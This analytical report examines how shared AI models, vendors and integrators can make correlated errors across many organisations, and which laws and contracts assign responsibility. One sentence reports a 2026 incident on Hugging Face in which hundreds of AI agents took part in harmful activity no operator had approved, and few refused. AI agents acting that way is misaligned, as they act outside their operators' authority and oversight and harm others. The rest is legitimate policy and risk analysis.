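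Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without sepsis 63 percent of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. These figures show that the model helped little, but they don't show how many patients it harmed, because doctors still recognised many of the cases it missed.

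One hospital's result could reflect local circumstances, but two other studies covered more hospitals. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network, where it scored between 55 and 73 percent on the same ranking measure. All nine scores were below Epic's figures, though some were much closer than others. Wong and another group of colleagues (2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems as the COVID-19 pandemic began. Alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

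The second study is the best evidence that one AI model can go wrong at many organisations at once. COVID-19 changed the patient population everywhere, and the same model produced extra alerts in much the same way across organisations. Some of these alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. But already overstretched nurses had to respond to them, and the University of Michigan switched its alerts off.

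Part of the problem lay in the design, so local staff could not easily have fixed it. The first version counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as one sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's ranking was right 87 percent of the time over the whole stay but only 53 percent of the time before anyone had ordered a blood culture, barely better than chance. Epic's second version, released in 2022, dropped antibiotic orders, and hospitals could train it on their own patients. Local training should make hospitals' errors less alike, though those errors still depend on Epic's choice of inputs and its definition of sepsis.

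### One integrator, many benefit systems

Comparing US states that hired the same integrator can test whether it repeats its mistakes. Pradhan and Liss (2024), of KFF Health News, counted 25 states that had hired Deloitte to build or run the systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The contracts were worth at least $6 billion. System errors caused eligible people in several of these states to lose their insurance. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Tennessee, one of Deloitte's clients, had unlawfully ended people's cover.

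Different faults can lead to the same result, so these cases don't establish that Deloitte copied a mistake from one state to the next. But one fault did recur across states. In 2023 federal officials found that around 30 states were running automatic renewals for whole households, although the rules required a separate decision for each person. Children could lose their insurance because the state lacked information about a parent. About half a million people got their insurance back.

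Deloitte works in 25 states, so at least a few of the states with this fault must have used another contractor or their own staff. Deloitte may have spread the mistake among its clients, but others evidently made it independently when they turned the same federal rule into software. The names of the affected states are public, and a much higher rate of the fault among Deloitte's clients than elsewhere would be fair evidence that the firm spread it. These systems follow rules that programmers wrote, so they are an analogy for AI rather than an example of it.

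### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An employer or insurer that chooses a different model from its competitors may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

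However, random picking is a weak baseline. A question about tax might have one tempting wrong answer and two silly ones, and two people who had never met would probably both choose the tempting one. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from the models. The same doubt applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. But if two insurers refuse a person for the same bad reason, the harm to that person is the same whatever caused the agreement.

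Knowing who developed a model only roughly predicts which other models will share its mistakes. In the 71-model data, Kim and colleagues found that two models from one company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Agreement rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate. But in the 349-model data, which cover open models, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and the same rise in accuracy only 5. Buying from another company seems to help, but accurate models make similar mistakes whoever develops them. Ross and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trading experiment, though with far fewer pairs of models.

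Some models are also more closely related than their names suggest. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who compared suppliers' names would have counted them as independent.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to detect such likeness from models' answers alone. If two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, and removed the part that text length and the mix of characters could explain. They then checked whether pairs that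 differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

They did on all ten, after adjustment for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22 (95 percent interval −0.31 to −0.12). When groups of five models voted, the groups chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. An organisation could use the method to compare two suppliers without knowing any right answers, but about nine in ten wrong majority votes would remain.

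Choosing among models' answers cannot help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. A regulator that compared suppliers two at a time could therefore underestimate how often all of them fail together. The 5.2 percent figure is a rough estimate, since 17 cases are compatible with a true rate between 3 and 8 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

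A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes this to shared errors, though weaker models would sometimes outvote a better one even if their errors were independent.

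Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. They had language models score real CVs against real job descriptions, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). Some of the CVs were a poor fit for the job, so a fair figure for comparison would be well above 0.3 percent. In another simulation, employers hired the best people when each used the newest model from a different company. Those models resembled each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

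Shared information can also make models fail together, as false commentary did in a simulated market that Ross and colleagues built. With neutral commentary, every trade by every model moved the price towards its true value. With false commentary, only 68 percent of trades by Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54 percent by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst. However, each market contained only one of these models, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a mixture would have been safer.

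The highest reported correlation between models' errors, an average of 0.77, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events. It is also one of the hardest to interpret, because surprises inflate it. If an event that every sensible forecaster rated at 10 percent happens, they are all wrong by the same amount, even if they never consulted each other. Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. He found no sign that they had, but the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

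### What a second vendor protects against

Suppose the insurer buys fraud detectors from two vendors, and each is unavailable on one day in a hundred for unrelated reasons. If staff can manage with either detector, having both prevents 99 percent of the outages the insurer would have with one.

It does much less about mistakes. If the two detectors accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of fraudulent claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is:

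*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂))

If two detectors each miss 20 percent of frauds and their errors are independent, 4 percent of frauds get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent do.

That correlation comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared how pairs drawn from 15 open models judged the same true and false statements. It read the judgements from the models' internal activity as well as from their written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted as true hardly changed, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another method, that share was slightly higher across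 families.

This follows from the formula. In the fraud example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of frauds that both detectors miss from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. But if the less similar detector is also slightly worse and misses 25 percent of frauds, the share goes back up to 9.5 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found that individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an insurer would do better to test pairs of models on its own claims than to choose a second model based on who made it.

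A second detector still helps. If staff investigate every claim that either detector flags, any of these pairs would miss about half as many frauds as one detector alone, though staff would also have more honest claims to investigate.

Both kinds of protection shrink if the two vendors use the same underlying model, a possibility that *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) also raises. The second vendor's judgements are then hardly independent of the first's, and if both vendors call the model through one provider, an outage at that provider will take down both.

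### How insurers and financial authorities judge the risk

Insurers have an interest in how often their clients fail together. Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the loss.

Much of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adds that more than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three model developers. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported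 a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Insurers find it hard to price a failure at a shared AI provider, partly because it hits many clients at once. Hurricanes do that too, but insurers can see one coming and have a scale for its strength. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* explains that a faulty model update comes without such a warning or scale.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI explicitly, but suggest that for now they exclude losses that start with a model provider. Such a policy would cover a business for an expensive mistake by its own AI agent, but not for a fault at the provider that also affected the provider's other customers. If many insurers adopt the same wording,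 clients hit by the same fault will all find out at the same time that they aren't covered.

Trout and colleagues also describe a worst-case scenario, not a forecast, in which $100 billion of direct damage leads to a slowdown that costs several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Many of the authors work for insurers, brokers or a company that underwrites AI, all of which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

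Financial authorities share the general worry. *The AI Resilience Gap* reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, sees the concentration of model and infrastructure providers as one way AI could cause systemic risk. Similar worries about cloud companies led the UK to create a regime for overseeing critical suppliers directly. According to Ross and colleagues, an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board warned in December 2025 that financial institutions with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that even separately built models may have the same vulnerabilities.

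These are judgements about what could happen, and none seems to come with a probability or an expected loss. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. A test that made one provider unavailable for a day would show which banks had a working backup, but not whether their systems made the same mistakes. To find that out, the authorities would have to give every bank's system the same difficult cases and compare the answers.

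### Why one fault may not reach everyone

A vendor can contain a bad update by sending it to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection data. If a vendor with 10,000 customers starts with 1 percent of them and stops at the first sign of trouble, 100 customers fail instead of 10,000. This works well for crashes, which show up within minutes. But an update that made a model refuse slightly too many claims could reach every customer before anyone noticed.

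Customers can protect themselves too by keeping backup providers, as most developers do, according to Trout and colleagues. Customers also use shared models in different ways, and *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* argues that the same error can have different financial consequences for insurers with different policies and calculations.

There seems to be no documented case of a shared AI model's wrong judgements causing a disaster across several sectors. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Those agents worked together as one group, so the attack isn't an example of one model failing separately at many organisations.

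The lack of such a disaster is somewhat reassuring, since many organisations have relied on a few models for several years. But wrong judgements are much harder to notice than outages. The tracking site Downdetector received reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour of Microsoft's failure in November 2026. No comparable service counts wrong refusals, and each insurer sees only its own refusals. Epic's sepsis model was already running in hundreds of hospitals when Wong and colleagues published their test of it.

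## Whom do current laws hold responsible: vendors, integrators or deployers?

Someone wrongly rejected by a shared AI system could blame the vendor that sold it, the integrator that set it up or the organisation that used it. EU law assigns most safety duties to whoever brings a system to market under its own name. In the United States, New York City makes employers responsible for their hiring tools, while Colorado divides the duties. A federal court in California has yet to decide whether a vendor is liable for rejecting its customers' job applicants. Firms that only give advice have hardly any duties under these laws.

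### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The Act also covers importers and distributors, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

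Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance. The motor insurer's claims tool in the earlier example would probably not count, because the Act's list includes no other kinds of insurance. A tool that a retailer buys to rank CVs is a clearer case. The company that built the tool is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

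| The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Check the quality of training and test data | Check that the data it feeds in suit the purpose |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it |
| Make the system keep logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
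| Document and test the system, and declare that it meets the rules | Tell workers and the people whom the decisions affect |
| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Stop using it and alert the provider if it appears dangerous |

For most systems on the high-risk list, the provider carries out the final assessment itself. The retailer may therefore receive a declaration that no outsider has checked, much as UK banks rely on vendors' assurances. Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that score credit or price life insurance, must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

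The developer of the language model inside the CV tool must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, but it doesn't have to test how well their products rank applicants.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed their start from August 2026, the date given in older papers, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, it is 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on several of the requirements, including risk management, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline*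 (2026).

Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A CV tool that gets a new model every few months would probably not stay exempt for long.

### When an integrator becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, an integrator, a customer or anyone else takes over the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, make a "substantial modification" to one, or change the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.

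A consultancy that advises the retailer to buy the CV tool, and writes the rules for using it, is neither a provider nor a deployer. The retailer has all the deployer's duties even if it copied every rule from the consultancy's template. If the template leaves out something the Act requires, a hundred clients could break the law in the same way. The consultancy would not have breached the Act, so the clients' only claim against it would be for bad advice.

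An integrator's duties depend on what it changes. If it moves the tool's cut-off score within the range that the instructions allow, it probably takes on no new ones. If it retrains the tool on the retailer's past hires and the provider never planned for that, it may well become the provider. It could also become the provider without changing a model, for example by connecting a general office assistant to the applicant database and instructing it to rank CVs. That would give an assistant that was not high-risk a purpose that is on the high-risk list.

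It isn't always clear whether the integrator or the client has become the provider. An organisation that "has an AI system developed" and puts it into service under its own name also counts as a provider. A bank that commissions a credit-scoring tool for its own use could therefore be both provider and deployer, even if the integrator wrote all the code. The bank would then have to produce technical documents about a system that only the integrator fully understands, so it needs a contractual right to that information.

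A vendor that rebrands another company's CV tool also becomes its provider, although the two companies can agree that the original maker will carry out the provider's duties. Without such an agreement, ten vendors selling one tool under ten names would each have to show that it complies. They would presumably all use the same test results from the original maker, so their ten declarations would be no better evidence of compliance than one.

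When someone else takes over as provider, the original provider must normally supply information and technical access. It can avoid this by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer of a general assistant can put such a ban in its terms of use, and an integrator that ignores the ban takes on the provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the developer's help.

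### Direct supervision of suppliers to finance

The AI Act regulates systems wherever people use them. In finance, the EU and the UK have also begun to supervise important technology suppliers directly, because so many banks and insurers depend on them.

The EU designates some technology suppliers to financial firms as critical under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets chose these suppliers. The authorities began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. For each supplier, they then considered how much the financial system depended on it, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it.

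The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in November 2025. The list published by ESMA includes cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, five large systems integrators (Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services), and IBM. It does not include McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, the Big Four accounting firms, OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA covers technology services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, so a firm that writes a bank's AI policy and then leaves would fall outside it, however many banks it advised.

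One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes, for instance to its security or its use of subcontractors. A supplier that withholds information risks a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The penalty doesn't apply to rejecting a recommendation, but the supplier has to explain why, and the authority can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

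The UK's rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* points out. The Treasury designated the first four in July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. That January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in its report on AI in finance that the Treasury use this power, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). More designations may follow, but there seem to have been none by early December. Accenture and the other integrators on the EU list are therefore not under direct oversight in the UK.

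UK regulators can gather information from the four companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They can also request section 166 reports, the detailed reviews they already require from banks (Claims Journal, 2024). Suppliers must cooperate during incidents and document how they manage risks.

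These powers are for keeping services running. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight is "limited to the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. If Microsoft's cloud fails and twenty banks can't process loans, the regulators clearly have a role. If a model on the same cloud refuses the same creditworthy people at all twenty banks, the service is still working. The regulators might address the problem indirectly by asking how Microsoft tests updates before release, but each bank remains responsible for the quality of its lending decisions.

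Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers even when those suppliers are under direct oversight. A bank can't cite Microsoft's designation for that oversight as proof that the bank checked Microsoft's service.

### New York City made employers responsible

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, they need an independent audit from the past year that compares selection rates by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. An employer can comply with the law even if the audit shows a large disparity.

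A vendor can arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer has to make sure one exists. This is awkward for an employer whose vendor won't share data or pay for an audit. It also means that a city inspector checking whether one widely used tool has been audited may have to look at hundreds of employers' websites.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had visibly published an audit.

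This doesn't mean that the compliance rate is 5 percent. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer that published nothing might have broken the law, decided that its recruiters had the final say, or used no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. Measuring compliance would take a list of employers that use covered tools, which the law doesn't require anyone to keep.

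The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, gives somewhat firmer evidence. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. This may be partly because calls to the city's hotline didn't get through to the department, as happened with three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. People who don't know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain.

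The 17 cases are only "potential" violations because the auditors had the same difficulty in seeing which tools a company used. But the difference between 1 and 17 at the same companies suggests that the department had not looked very hard. Weak enforcement may account for much of the silence that Wright and colleagues found, and a law that put the duty on vendors might have worked no better under the same department.

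### Is a vendor the employer's agent?

US federal law bans employment discrimination by employers, employment agencies and their agents. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the companies.

In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday part of their traditional role of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The software's degree of automation mattered to this conclusion. The claim would be much weaker against the vendor of a spreadsheet that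 sorts applicants by a rule the employer wrote.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have said the same, although a court in Workday's district decided the opposite in 2017. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the judge's much-discussed order of 6 March 2026 changed little.

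The plaintiffs amended their complaint three weeks later, and in June the judge refused to dismiss most of it (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). According to Duane Morris, that ruling was mainly about procedure, including whether the claims had enough connection to California. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has also approved notice to potential members of the group and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list.

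The court has allowed the case to continue on the theory that a vendor can be an agent, but Fellows (2026) notes in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that vendor liability is still undecided. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminated. The plaintiffs have to show that the tools disadvantaged a protected group, which may be hard because customers set up the software differently. Testing each position separately, as the pymetrics researchers did, might help the plaintiffs, but it could also strengthen an argument that the applicants' experiences differ too much for a single case.

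If the agent theory succeeds, it could extend to some integrators. An integrator that runs an employer's screening system and decides who fails has taken over part of the employer's role, but a consultancy that only recommended the system has not. Vendors would also have a reason to make customers choose their own cut-off scores, so that the employer appears to make the decision. Employers' settings might then vary more, or employers might all accept the score the vendor recommends.

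A ruling against Workday would not free its customers from liability. An employer can't escape discrimination law by giving hiring work to an agent, and applicants could use Workday's customer list to find more companies to sue.

### Colorado divides the duties

Colorado's governor signed an AI law in May 2026, replacing a 2024 law that had never taken effect. The earlier law would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments. The new one mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the result, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

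The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, education and public benefits. A "developer" under the bill can be a company that builds such a system, sells it, makes a component for it or turns another system into one. A vendor that resells a CV tool is therefore a developer, as is an integrator that converts an AI office assistant into a CV tool, but a firm that only gives advice is not.

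An integrator that retrains an existing CV tool on a client's past hires is harder to classify. In the EU, the retraining could make the integrator a provider if the original provider had not planned for it. Colorado's rule on modifications covers changes to a system's purpose, and the retrained tool still ranks CVs, so the integrator would probably be a developer only if the retrained part counted as a new component.

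Developers must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also tell deployers about material updates, including material changes to default settings. If the vendor of a CV tool lowers its default cut-off from 60 to 50 and this materially affects the results, it must alert each deployer directly, even if it also publishes release notes. The law doesn't give deployers a right to refuse the update.

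Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. Anyone who gets a bad result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days, and can ask for the system's name, version and developer. Someone rejected by six employers could in principle find out that all six used the same version of the same tool. Deployers must also offer a review by a person with the authority to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

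The law has large exceptions. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms automatically counts as complying with this law in its insurance business, and most of the law doesn't apply to healthcare providers except when they act as employers. A chatbot is exempt if nobody sells or configures it for important decisions and its terms of use prohibit such decisions. The developer of a general assistant can therefore avoid most duties by forbidding this use, and responsibility moves to whoever ignores the ban, as it does under the EU's Article 25.

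Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before any enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post. New York's experience suggests these resources won't be enough to find companies that publish nothing.

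The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which was challenging the earlier law, obtained a court order suspending enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on its request for an injunction. The order, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. The litigation could therefore delay enforcement, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that a statement of that kind isn't binding. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, therefore wants at least a year's delay after the final rules.

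California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they apply only when a system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. For that involvement to count, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a reviewer must understand the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An integrator can therefore take a client's hiring tool outside California's rules by adding such a review step. Colorado's law would still cover the tool if its score affected who got the job.

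### How contracts move the cost to clients

A law can make a vendor responsible to regulators or applicants, but the vendor's contracts determine how much of the cost it can pass on to clients. In a *disclaimer*, the vendor denies responsibility for a problem, for instance by stating that it doesn't guarantee accurate results. A *liability cap* limits what the client can recover, often to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. In an *indemnity*, one party promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other.

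Suppose a vendor charges 100 employers $200,000 a year each for a CV tool, and a flaw costs every employer $3 million in damages and legal fees. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, each employer can recover at most $200,000, or about 7 percent of its loss. The vendor pays at most $20 million, and its clients are left with at least $280 million. A vendor with this cap never owes its clients more than a year's fees, no matter how many of them a flaw affects or how badly, so it has less reason to worry about a failure that hits all of them at once.

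Vendors have a reasonable argument for liability caps. A company that charges $200,000 can't insure every client's hiring decisions without raising its price sharply, and the client controls how it uses the scores. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap or an exception for discrimination claims, but a small firm that clicks "accept" on standard terms can't. There seem to be no good public figures on how often vendors pay for their clients' losses from AI, because most contracts and settlements are confidential.

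If Mobley wins, Workday can't use the liability caps in its contracts with employers to limit what it owes applicants, because the applicants never signed those contracts. But a vendor could then ask its customers to reimburse it if their contracts include an indemnity that covers the claim, so an employer could end up paying for a flaw it had no means of finding. Smith, Gambrell & Russell expect the case to increase the risk of disputes over indemnities.

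Colorado's law bars developers and deployers from using contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between them according to their part in the violation. Suppose an applicant wins $1 million, and the vendor is 70 percent at fault because its tool marked down people with gaps in their employment. An indemnity that made the employer repay the vendor's $700,000 would be void. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this rule.

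A vendor can still protect itself in several ways. It isn't liable under this part of the law if a client uses the tool for something the vendor never intended, so a narrower description of the intended use will protect it more often. An indemnity is valid if the vendor supplied the required documents. Either side can also buy insurance, although some insurers now exclude AI. The law doesn't mention liability caps, so they may remain enforceable unless a court decides that a particular cap has the same effect as a banned indemnity.

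The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability to the injured person by contract, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

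Consultancies limit their liability by contract too. A client that follows bad advice about AI may be able to recover its losses up to the cap in the consultancy's terms of engagement. A job applicant who is harmed by the same advice has no contract with the consultancy and would usually have to sue the employer.

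## Do safety measures reach further through intermediaries than through deployers?

Safety measures aimed at intermediaries can reach much further than measures aimed at deployers, because a change to one vendor's product can alter what hundreds of employers do, while a lawsuit against one employer usually affects only that employer. But measures aimed at intermediaries miss organisations that build their own AI, and clients can undo some of them. Intermediaries also can't ensure safety alone, because they rarely see what happens to people after a system makes a recommendation.

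### Calculating reach

The reach of a safety measure is the share of actual deployments whose practice it changes. For a measure aimed at intermediaries, it is roughly:

reach = *s* × *c* × *k*

Here *s* is the share of deployments that pass through the intermediaries the measure covers, *c* is the share of those deployments whose intermediary complies, and *k* is the share of the complying intermediaries' clients that keep the measure.

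Suppose a government asks vendors of claims software to log every recommendation by default. Of 1,000 insurers that use AI for claims, 800 buy it from a vendor. The vendors that comply serve 640 of them, and 448 of those leave the log switched on. The measure therefore reaches about 45 percent of the insurers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7).

| Change to the example | Reach |
|---|---|
| No change | 44.8% |
| 90% of insurers buy from a vendor, not 80% | 50.4% |
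| Vendors serving 90% of buyers comply, not 80% | 50.4% |
| 80% of clients keep the log, not 70% | 51.2% |
| All clients keep the log | 64.0% |
| Vendors serving only 30% of buyers comply | 16.8% |

Raising any factor by one percentage point increases reach by the product of the other two, so raising the lowest factor helps most. In the original example, it hardly matters which factor the government works on, but in the bottom row, another point of compliance by vendors adds 0.56 points of reach, while persuading another 1 percent of clients to keep the log adds only 0.24.

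Compliance has to be weighted by deployments. If one of ten vendors serves half the market and refuses to comply, 90 percent of vendors comply but *c* is 50 percent. One company's decision can halve a measure's reach, which can't happen with a rule that a thousand insurers each have to follow.

The formula also overstates reach if some clients would have kept a log anyway. If a quarter of the 448 insurers already kept one, the measure changed practice at only 336, and its reach is about 34 percent.

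A rule for deployers covers every insurer, including those that built their own system. In the example, it would reach further than the vendor default if it changed practice at more than 45 percent of insurers. That could happen in banking, where supervisors already inspect individual firms. It seems less likely under a law like New York City's on hiring tools, since researchers found published audits from very few of the employers they checked.

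A government can also use both measures. If the rule for deployers would change practice at 40 percent of insurers, and those insurers were as likely as the rest to get the log from their vendor, the two measures together would reach about 67 percent (1 − 0.552 × 0.6). The real figure would probably be lower, because the careful insurers that follow rules also tend to keep safe defaults.

For AI, the factors are mostly unknown. Microsoft's experience with login security suggests that *k* can exceed 80 percent for a setting that rarely inconveniences anyone. The share that passes through intermediaries depends on which intermediaries a measure covers. In UK finance, a measure aimed only at third-party suppliers could have reached at most 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. A measure aimed at the companies that host the underlying models would also cover many systems that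 banks assembled themselves.

### A measure can reach everyone and do little

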